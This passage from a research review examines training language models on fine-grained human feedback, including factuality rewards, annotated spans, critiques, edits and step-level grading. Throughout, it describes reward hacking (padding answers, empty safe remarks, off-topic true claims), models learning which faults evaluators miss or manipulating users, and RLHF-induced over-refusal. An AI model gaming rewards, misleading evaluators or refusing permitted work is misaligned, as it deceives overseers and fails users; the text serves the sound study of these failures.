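Padding an answer still raises its average a little, but deleting the error now raises it more. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that one safe sentence scores as high as a full and correct answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that averages the factuality scores of a model's reasoning steps and adds a separate reward for the right final answer, which a model can't earn with a safe sentence.

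Researchers have seen both kinds of exploit in practice. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), small models received +1 for every sentence of reasoning that an automatic checker found faithful to a given text and −1 for every other sentence. The models learned to write correct sentences that added no information. In response, the researchers penalized each sentence according to how much it resembled an earlier one. The study measured faithfulness and answer accuracy, and it had no human evaluators whom the models could deceive.

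Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a reward for the share of true claims led to shorter, less detailed answers. Counting true claims as well opened another route. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in one of their early experiments replied that he was an immigration lawyer and went on to recite a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their remedy adds three terms, with F for the number of true claims and T for all claims:

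R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ B

The first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail, but each further fact adds less than the one before. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. On six sets of questions, the trained model's share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower on average and its answers had 23 per cent more true claims, with no loss in helpfulness. Software made all these measurements, which describe average quality.

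Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce this work in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, with less encouraging results. They retrained five factuality methods and compared them on one model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. None was substantially better than the untrained model. In the three-part reward, the relevance term had little influence, and the reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims in an answer. About 36 per cent of the biographies written by the model trained on this reward contained at least one such claim. That model was trained for only a tenth of the original number of steps, so the result is better evidence of what the reward encourages than of what full training would achieve.

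One of the five methods, FactAlign, is closer to Fine-Grained RLHF because it labels each sentence separately, though the labels come from an automatic fact-checker. The FactAlign paper reported a gain of 24.8 points on a score that combines accuracy with the number of true claims. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model, it gained 2.7 points over its starting point, and their own retrained version lost 2.6. Their retraining left out a set of general-purpose examples, and the FactAlign paper also found no gain without those. The sentence labels alone therefore don't explain the published improvement. In the common test, 34.3 per cent of the claims in FactAlign's biographies were supported, against 35.1 per cent for the untrained model.

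Amatya and colleagues measured average factuality, again mostly with software. Two of them also checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the software was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected, so training on its verdicts would often penalise a model for making true claims.

A yes-or-no reward has even outperformed a claim-by-claim score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed the three-part reward) gave a model a reward of one if a checker found no conflict between its answer and a set of web pages, and zero otherwise. They compared this with a reward equal to the share of the answer's claims that the pages supported.

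| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Score for general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Yes or no | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The model trained with the claim-by-claim reward shifted towards facts that were true but irrelevant, or so general that they could hardly be false. With the yes-or-no reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). When the penalty for drifting was weak, the model exploited the yes-or-no reward by writing answers too short to contain mistakes.

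The comparison is only limited evidence against fine-grained feedback. The claim-by-claim reward combined its checks into one number for the whole answer, so it didn't identify which claim had failed. It also looked for support, which a true claim can lack if the search misses the right page, while the yes-or-no reward looked for contradictions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues converted the claim-by-claim score into a yes or no with a threshold of one half, helpfulness still suffered, so the choice of checker may explain part of the difference. Software produced all the scores, which measured average quality.

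Other projects keep the location of errors in the training signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. The probes find factual statements in the model's output and distinguish supported ones from invented ones, and their results serve as the reward. A language model with web search supplied the labels. *SOPO* (2026) uses spans marked by people, but to train a model that detects false statements, which is rewarded for how closely its spans match the human ones. This reward measures average accuracy, so a detector can score well and still miss falsehoods that the annotators also missed.

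### Rewriting what annotators dislike

Marked spans can also be used without a reward model. CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on its own successive rewrites of passages that annotators disliked. The model answered questions that required analysis or invention based on a supplied document, such as a restaurant review, a news report or a research paper. Annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers. Llama revised answers using the document, the liked and disliked spans and the annotator's reasons.

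The researchers then trained the same model on several kinds of preference pair. Four people compared the resulting models' answers on 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge compared them on 138. In the table, the gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often one model's answer beats the other's.

| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
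| Imitation of the rewritten answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two ordinary answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer against first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on successive edits leads the one trained on ordinary choices by 169 points, which means that judges should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because there were only 263 human comparisons spread over seven models. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 247 points, which is equivalent to winning between just over half and about 81 per cent of comparisons. The 22-point lead over the model trained on full rewrites could easily be due to chance, and the automatic judge also found no clear difference between these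 two models.

Full rewrites did about as well as separate edits, so telling the model which change answered which complaint seems to have added little. Most of the gain over ordinary choices between two answers must come from something that both kinds of rewriting share. That could be the human marks, or it could be the second attempt, since ordinary pairs contain only first drafts. A model may improve its draft simply because someone asks it to try again.

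To test whether the human marks helped, the researchers would have needed to train a model on rewrites made without them. They could have asked Llama to improve its answers with no guidance, told it only that a reader had disliked them, or highlighted passages at random. If these rewrites had trained an equally good model, the annotators' work would have been unnecessary. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that a language model might supply the marks, but they had not tried it.

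The groups also differed in other ways. The models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the rewritten answers, while the model trained on ordinary choices started from the original Llama. This probably matters little by itself, because imitation alone left the rating unchanged. The researchers also picked the best of four training formulas for each kind of pair. Standard DPO worked best for ordinary choices, but on successive edits it sometimes wrecked the model, perhaps because the two texts in a pair were nearly identical.

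Human judges in this study chose the answers they preferred, and nobody checked whether those answers were true. Annotators could object to a factual error or a misused source, but they could also give quoting or citing the document as a reason for liking a passage. An annotator who failed to check an invented quotation could therefore mark it as a strength, and the model would be given that mark when it rewrote the answer.

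### The same marks, used in detail or in bulk

Translation research has come closer to providing the missing control, because professionals have marked the errors in tens of thousands of outputs. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained models on the full marks and on cruder summaries of them. Both versions came from the same annotations, so the comparison shows the effect of the detail.

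Their method treats an output in three parts. It trains the model to imitate everything before the first error. For each marked span it adds a penalty of

−w log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole span and w is the severity, scored as in the study by Freitag and colleagues except that no error counts for more than 5. The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows steeply as p approaches one. The method ignores unmarked text after the first error, because it continues a sentence that the model should no longer be writing.

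Penalising the span as a unit lets training lower the probability of the part that caused the error without having to lower the rest. Suppose a model translates a phrase meaning "a blessing in adversity" as "a blessing in disguise", and writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". A translator would mark the whole word, but only "dis" needs to become less likely, because "guise" is a good continuation once "dis" has been written.

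The table gives the results on MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation errors where lower scores are better. All the trained models also had access to human reference translations.

| Training | Information from the marks | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitate every translation | None | 3.16 | 4.09 |
| DPO on pairs of translations | Total error score | 3.56 | 4.06 |
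| Penalise any translation with an error | Error or no error | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Imitate only error-free translations | Error or no error | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Penalise marked spans | Location and severity | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Training on marked errors gave the best results for both languages, and for German its lead over every other method was statistically significant. But developers could get most of the improvement from yes-or-no judgements by discarding the translations judged faulty. Professionals made these judgements after searching each translation for errors, so the translations were checked more carefully than is usual for a quick verdict.

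In a further test without the reference translations, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. The German score (lower is better) improved from 3.57 to 3.49 when the model was no longer trained to imitate marked text, to 3.33 when training also penalised that text, and to 2.94 when training also ignored everything after the first error. This last step gave the largest improvement in German and required knowing only where the first error began, but it made no difference for Chinese.

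MetricX was trained on some of the same professional marks, which could inflate its scores for a model trained on them. Training on marked spans also scored highest on COMET, a second automatic metric that was not trained on those marks, though for Chinese the lead over filtering was almost zero. No people judged these translations, and both metrics estimate average quality.

Software can also provide feedback in place of the professional. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model whose reward combines a language model's separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. *PAMT* (2026) rewards each step of a model's reasoning by how much it raises the probability of a reference translation, and spreads the reward evenly over the tokens in that step. Both methods are designed to improve translations on average, and neither marks errors in the finished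 text.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used error spans predicted by a program called xCOMET. One version of the training gave every word a reward based on the predicted severity of any error in it. Another averaged the same predictions into one reward per sentence. On an automatic quality scale, English-to-German translations scored 88.27 with word rewards and 87.10 with sentence rewards, against 86.94 for the original model.

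The reward values assigned to each severity mattered about as much as the location of the errors. Ramos and colleagues got their best results with 8 points for a correct word, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. When they used the standard translation penalties (0, −1, −5 and −25) or just +1 and −1, word rewards did no better than sentence rewards in an English-to-French test. They attribute this to the sudden jumps between values, which can make training unstable. Under the successful scheme, even a critical error gets a positive reward, so extra words increase the total, as extra sentences did in the padding calculation. Limiting how far each update can change the model helps contain this problem, and a translation has less room for padding than an open answer.

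Human judges saw a smaller difference than the software did. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations out of 100. One gave translations from the model trained with word rewards an average of 66.9 and those from the model trained with sentence rewards 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. In a second test, with a different model and longer texts, translations trained with word rewards averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than with sentence rewards, and the advantage was greatest on the longest texts. These scores measure only average quality, and a fluent mistranslation that xCOMET overlooks still receives a reward of 8 for every word.

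## Does training on explanations and corrections work better than training on verdicts?

Software can easily turn a marked error into a number. Comments such as "I can't find this survey, and you left out the drawbacks" are harder to use, and researchers have tried several ways of training on them.

| Method | What happens to the comment on the street-tree answer |
|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | A model rewrites the answer using the comment, and the policy learns to imitate the new version |
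| Train a critic | A reward model learns to write comments like this one before it gives a verdict |
| Reward the changed words | Someone corrects the answer, and training penalises the deleted words and favours the new ones |
| Learn to do without the comment | The policy answers again with the comment in view, and training makes that second answer more likely as a first answer |

Comments and corrections from people have improved models in several experiments, mostly by a few points. Researchers have rarely compared them with verdicts on equal terms, and the results of those comparisons conflict. The largest gains come from experiments in which a language model wrote the comments, so they don't show how much comments from people would help.

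### Revising an answer and imitating the revision

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected human comments on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, an annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. An instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3 then used the comment to generate five revisions of the third summary. The researchers asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the comment, kept the one it rated highest, and trained the original GPT-3 to imitate that revision.

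Human judges compared the results with people's summaries of 698 other posts.

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on people's summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |

Training on revisions did best, but its lead over training on people's summaries could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

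Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model. The chosen summaries beat those of every model in the table. However, the model trained on revisions wrote only one summary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Using both methods together worked best. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, judges preferred the result to a human summary 50.8 per cent of the time, though this was in a separate evaluation.

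The researchers also asked for revisions without giving the model any comment, a control that CH-Wang and colleagues did not run when they had a model rewrite the passages annotators disliked. Judges preferred these revisions to the first drafts 59.4 per cent of the time. They preferred revisions made with the comment 63.9 per cent of the time, or 69.1 per cent when the best of five was chosen. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking for another attempt. The comment had a clearer effect on whether the revision fixed the fault the annotator had named, which happened 49.6 per cent of the time with the comment and 30.8 per cent without it.

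Who writes the comments may matter too. In an unpublished 2022 study, the same group wrote the comments themselves, often saying what the summary should include, and 100 comments were enough for the method to beat the instruction-following model. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the method did worse than that model.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied the method to short Python programs. They selected problems that their six-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 attempts. Annotators explained what was wrong with one of the failed programs and repaired it with as few changes as possible. The researchers used 44 of these examples to train a second model to repair programs using such explanations. It then tried to repair programs for 128 other problems and succeeded at least once on 78 of them.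 The researchers trained the final model on only those 78 repaired programs.

| Training data | Share of programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Standard solutions to the same problems | 22% |
| Comments and repairs by an OpenAI model | 19–25% |
| Repairs by people | 33% |
| Repairs by a model using people's comments | 36% |

The standard solutions were also correct, so correctness can't explain why the repaired programs were better training data. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a repaired program is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the model would have written. The human comments may have helped mainly because they led to correct programs in the model's own style. The three-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence because there were only 100 test problems.

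This experiment did not include a comparison with training on verdicts, but verdicts alone would have taught the model almost nothing, because the model had failed every attempt at these problems. A comment can lead the model to a correct program that it would not have found by itself.

### Reward models that write critiques

Developers can also use explanations to improve the reward model, leaving the policy's training unchanged. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this at NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators compared two answers to a prompt, recorded how much better one was, and explained why. The researchers used about 6,800 of these comparisons to train versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some versions wrote an explanation and then a verdict, some gave only the verdict, and others scored each answer with a single number.

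They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. The table includes the overall score and the scores for two of the four categories.

| Reward model | Overall | Difficult conversations | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 without this training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
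| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Score, trained on the strength of preferences | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Best scoring model, also trained on ratings | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

A model trained to write the explanations did worse overall than one trained on the verdicts alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model may work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's reasons. The training method may also have contributed, because the verdict is only one of the many words a model must learn when it imitates a whole explanation. Explanations did help slightly with difficult conversations, the category closest to the training data. The researchers caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could change the result.

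Later work uses human explanations to grade a model's output instead of as text for it to copy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Even when the choice was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34 per cent.

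A critique counted as "flawed" if an automatic comparison found that it did not match the main points of a human one. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, the best version of this comparison agreed with their labels 92 per cent of the time. The same language model agreed only 73 per cent of the time when it judged the critiques without a human one for reference. The sample is small, but it suggests that a human explanation contains information that a strong model would otherwise miss.

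A wrong choice earned nothing, a right choice earned one point, and a right choice with a matching critique earned a bonus. Two models trained this way chose the better answer more often than models rewarded only for the choice. The human verdicts were the same in both conditions, so this is evidence that explanations can improve training beyond what verdicts achieve alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn each human critique into a checklist. They had 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. A language model extracted the checklists from the critiques, and a second model learned to write similar ones for the remaining pairs. The bonus for a critique is

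q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points on the checklist that the critique makes correctly, u the number it leaves out, and e the number it gets wrong. Suppose the checklist for the street-tree answer has two points, that the survey can't be found and that the drawbacks are missing. A critique that mentions only the drawbacks scores 2/3. One that also praises the survey as solid evidence scores 1/2. Li and colleagues report better results than verdict-only training on seven tests of reward models.

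*RLBFF* (2025) reduces human comments to separate yes-or-no principles, each with a quoted passage as evidence. It argues that a reward for one specific principle is harder to hack than a reward for general quality. As with separate rewards for separate faults, this depends on whether the principles cover the fault the model exploits.

### Human comments and edits on a large scale

The critiques that Li and colleagues used come from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's next dataset, which drew on more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words. They could look up facts online but not consult a language model. Other annotators then edited some of the answers based on the comments. The training data covered about 82,000 answers with comments and 14,000 with edits.

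The researchers trained a feedback model to write comments and an editing model to make edits. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the editing model revises it. To test whether the comments mattered, the researchers trained another editing model on the same edits without the comments. A language model judged the answers.

| Answers | Easier prompts (AlpacaEval) | Harder prompts (Arena Hard) |
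|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |

The editor did better without comments on easier prompts, but on harder ones it improved on the draft only when given comments. The scores are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. Wang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that specific advice is useful mainly when the task is difficult.

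Neither people nor models reliably followed the comments. Early in the project, human editors often ignored them and made the changes they thought were needed. The model trained to imitate the edits left about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Human editors had kept most of the text, so copying the original was a good way to imitate them. The researchers corrected this with further training on preference pairs, which ranked a good edit above both an edit that ignored the comments and no edit at all.

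They also compared the system with an ordinary reward model that picked the best of 16 drafts, which raised the score on harder prompts from 85.0 to 88.5. The score rose to 91.0, for a similar amount of generated text, when the reward model instead picked from eight drafts that had each been commented on and edited. As in the summary experiment, comments worked best combined with verdicts.

In a small test of a scaled-up version of the system, people also saw an improvement. Of 44 valid comparisons, they preferred the edited answer in 16 and the first draft in 7, and rated the two about the same in 21. If coin tosses had decided the 23 preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

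Finally, the researchers trained models to give the edited answers directly. The model that had written the drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on the harder prompts. Another 70-billion-parameter model rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was learning from a stronger model's answers, so the comments and edits don't account for the whole gain.

### Rewarding the words that changed

A correction shows which words someone replaced, and training can use that directly. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used minimal edits to the less preferred answer in each preference pair. The abstract attributes these edits to annotators, but in the experiments Anthropic's Claude 2 made them, and Claude also judged the finished models. The study therefore tests corrections as a training format, but not corrections made by humans.

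Their reward model gives every token a score, and an answer's total is the average:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Training raises the edited answer's average token score above the original's. As with other corrections, the text that both versions share should cancel out, but here only if the versions are the same length and the unchanged tokens keep the same scores. Deleting the survey sentence from the street-tree answer would make the edited version shorter, so the remaining sentences would count for more in it. Adding a sentence on drawbacks causes another problem, because training can reward the new words but the original contains no particular words to penalise for the omission.

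A seven-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary preference pairs beat a fixed reference model 46.5 per cent of the time. When trained on the edited pairs, it won 51.2 per cent of the time with a single reward per answer and 51.6 per cent with a reward per token. That 0.4-point difference is within the 1.8-point margin of error, so nearly all the gain came from the edits. However, the reward per token halved reinforcement learning time.

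Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, obtained word-level rewards without new feedback. They trained a reward model to output the preferred answer in a pair when given the rejected one, and to repeat the preferred answer unchanged. When the policy writes a response, the reward model produces its own version of it. The policy's tokens receive +1 until the two versions first differ. After that, a token receives −1 if the reward model would have written a different token at that point, and 0 otherwise.

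The word-level reward reduced two familiar kinds of reward hacking. On dialogue summaries, ordinary RLHF made a small model's outputs about 10 per cent longer, compared with 1 per cent under the word-level reward. On questions about dangerous topics, ordinary RLHF taught models to refuse so often that their helpfulness scores collapsed, while the word-level reward mostly preserved helpfulness and made answers safer. Zhou and colleagues call this signal language feedback, but it adds no information to the original verdicts. It can stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, but if people preferred a false answer, the reward model learns to write that answer.

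### Learning to do without the comment

Users want a good answer without having to criticise a bad one first. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback mostly improved the model's second attempt, with little effect on its first. They tested two remedies on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using comments from a Qwen model almost 30 times its size.

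In self-distillation, the policy answers a question, reads the comment and answers again. Training then adjusts the probability of the second answer as a response to the original question alone, in proportion to

A = R(second answer) − average R(first answers)

where R is the reward. The choice of comparison matters. Suppose one of eight first answers is correct and, after comments, all eight second answers are. Compared with one another, the second answers all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Compared with the first answers, each scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

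The other remedy, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the comment on its own answer, alongside the usual reward. The policy can then learn even from a failed attempt. Song and colleagues calculate that with rewards alone, a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to get a usable signal.

| Task | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
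|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| School competition mathematics | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, score out of 10 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

These figures are for first attempts. The gains were large on the puzzles and small in mathematics, where the training and test problems differed more.

Song and colleagues also replaced each comment with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. The policy still had a second attempt, but without an explanation of what had gone wrong. Self-distillation then worked less well on both the logic puzzles and mathematics. This is the closest experiment in this area to a direct comparison of explanations with binary correctness judgements. But the comments came from a much larger model, which could pass on some of its own ability to solve the problems,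 whereas a hurried person who can't solve a problem could not.

Other recent work also relies on automatic feedback. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, train a shopping recommender on reviews from a simulated customer, who can explain that a book was off-topic or that they had already read it. Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use error messages from running code. A model can mislead a human reader more easily than it can game error messages, so success with one kind of feedback is weak evidence about the other.

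### When the explanation misses the fault

An annotator who believes the invented survey might write, "Good use of evidence, but you should mention the drawbacks." A revision based on this comment would add the drawbacks but keep the survey, so the policy would learn to imitate a more complete answer with the same false claim. A checklist drawn from the comment could include "gives precise evidence", so a reward model that correctly identified the survey as fake would score lower. A corrected version would leave the survey sentence unchanged, so that sentence would receive no penalty. Under the scoring rule of Zhou and colleagues, a reward model that had learned to keep such sentences could even give the sentence a positive score.

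Common ways of cleaning the data could make this worse. For each answer, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three comments whose overall ratings agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. But when an answer contains a persuasive falsehood, the outlier may be the only annotator who checked it. If four annotators call an answer perfectly helpful and a fifth reports that the survey it cites doesn't exist, this rule discards the fifth comment.

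Explanations also don't always address accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a related collection of comparisons, 49.4 per cent of the written reasons contained words associated with correctness, by a rough keyword count. Many of the answers whose reasons lacked those words may have had no errors to mention. But the instructions limited annotators to one or two sentences, which left little room to describe a second fault.

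Even an accurate comment can lead to a bad revision. A model told "I can't find this survey" could delete the sentence or invent a reference. Scheurer and colleagues selected revisions by asking a language model whether they incorporated the comment, and an invented reference might well pass that check. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues guarded against bad revisions better by checking the annotators' comments by hand and keeping only repaired programs that passed the tests. When they gave their model comments meant for other programs, the chance of at least one correct repair in ten attempts fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent. Tests can catch the failed repairs that result from a misguided comment on a program, but someone would have to recheck the facts in a revised answer about street trees.

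Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a reward model for the share of the human's points that its critique covered tended to cause reward hacking. A critique that lists every conceivable fault will cover most of the human's points. Their chosen measure also includes the share of the critique's own points that match the human's. If a person makes two points and a critique makes eight, including both of those, the critique covers all of the person's points but scores only 0.4 on the combined measure. This prevents padding, but the measure still depends on the person having identified the right faults.

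Song and colleagues did not test one risk of feedback modelling. A policy that learns to predict which faults an evaluator will mention also learns something about which faults the evaluator will overlook. Whether training would exploit this depends on the reward, which in their puzzles and mathematics problems came from checking the answer.

None of these experiments measured the false approval rate or tested whether people who write explanations are harder to mislead than people who give verdicts. Scheurer and colleagues took a first step on a related question by measuring how far their models moved from their starting point. Earlier research had found that models trained on verdicts pick up more undesirable behaviour the further they move. The model trained on revisions moved further than the one trained on people's summaries, but the researchers could not say whether this also led to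 more undesirable behaviour.

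## Does grading each step of reasoning resist gaming better than grading the answer?

Researchers have tested step grading more thoroughly than any other form of fine-grained feedback, mostly on mathematics. Software can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can compare the reward a model earns with whether its answer is correct.

Step grades work well for picking the best of several solutions, and they can expose bad reasoning behind a correct answer. They have worked less well as a training reward. Policies have learned to pad solutions with trivial steps, squeeze a whole solution into one step, or write nothing of substance. In these cases, the policy exploited a reward model that predicts step grades, and no person graded the policy's outputs.

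### From step labels to a single score

In process supervision, annotators label the steps of a solution in order, usually stopping at the first mistake. Developers then train a process reward model to predict these labels. This language model reads the problem and the solution so far and scores each step, typically with the probability that it is correct. An outcome reward model instead learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer was right.

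To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. In an invented example, five friends buy tickets at £8 each, get a quarter off the total and pay with a £50 note. Asked how much change they get, a model writes:

1. Five tickets at £8 cost £40.
2. A quarter of £40 is £10.
3. So the friends pay £10.
4. The change from £50 is £40.

Step 3 is wrong, because the friends pay £30 and get £20 back. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3. Suppose a process reward model scores the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows five ways of combining step scores, applied to this solution and three other responses. One is a correct solution whose four steps score 0.9 each. Another is the faulty solution with three trivial steps, also scoring 0.9 each, inserted before its last step. The third is the single remark "Let's work this out carefully", which contains no error and scores 0.95.

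| Response | Last | Minimum | Product | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solution | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Correct solution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| Faulty solution, padded | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 5.5 |
| Empty remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The minimum and the product clearly reflect the mistake, while the last score barely does. The sum ranks the padded faulty solution above the correct one because each extra clean step adds to the total, as clean sentences did in the factuality rewards. But the sum is also the only rule that ranks the correct solution above the empty remark. A policy can exploit every rule in the table, either by padding its solution or by making an empty remark.

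The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores measure. Some process reward models estimate the chance that the solution so far will lead to the right answer, so the last score is a sensible summary. Others estimate whether each step is correct in itself, so the minimum or the product of the scores is suitable.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at Google's DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correctly answered problems, how often the solution contained at least one wrong step. A yes-or-no check of the final answer would approve these solutions despite their faulty reasoning. In one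 of them, the model multiplied the right numbers and got the right answer, but wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

To label the steps, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or would have to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

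Each trained model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
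| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. That comparison tests worked examples rather than step grades. The last four rows show the effect of human step grades: replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model changed each error rate by less than one percentage point. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model. In the last row, the rate of faulty reasoning is 0.5 per cent if both annotators had to object and 7.1 per cent if one objection was enough.

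The outcome reward model did so well because it had in effect learned to grade steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, but when the reward is a user's satisfaction, manipulating the user may be an effective way to raise it. The process reward model started from a copy of the outcome reward model, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

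### 800,000 human step labels

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. They also collected far more human feedback. Their published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before the main round, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions.

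Most of the solutions sent to labellers had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model. The model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, and the labels would show which. After each of ten rounds, the researchers retrained the model on all the labels collected so far. In a simulation, one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

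The final process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 candidates for each. Its lead over the outcome reward model widened as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the process reward model was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

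The two reward models learned from different solutions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of step labels. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that the earlier DeepMind study found only a small benefit because it had too few step labels.

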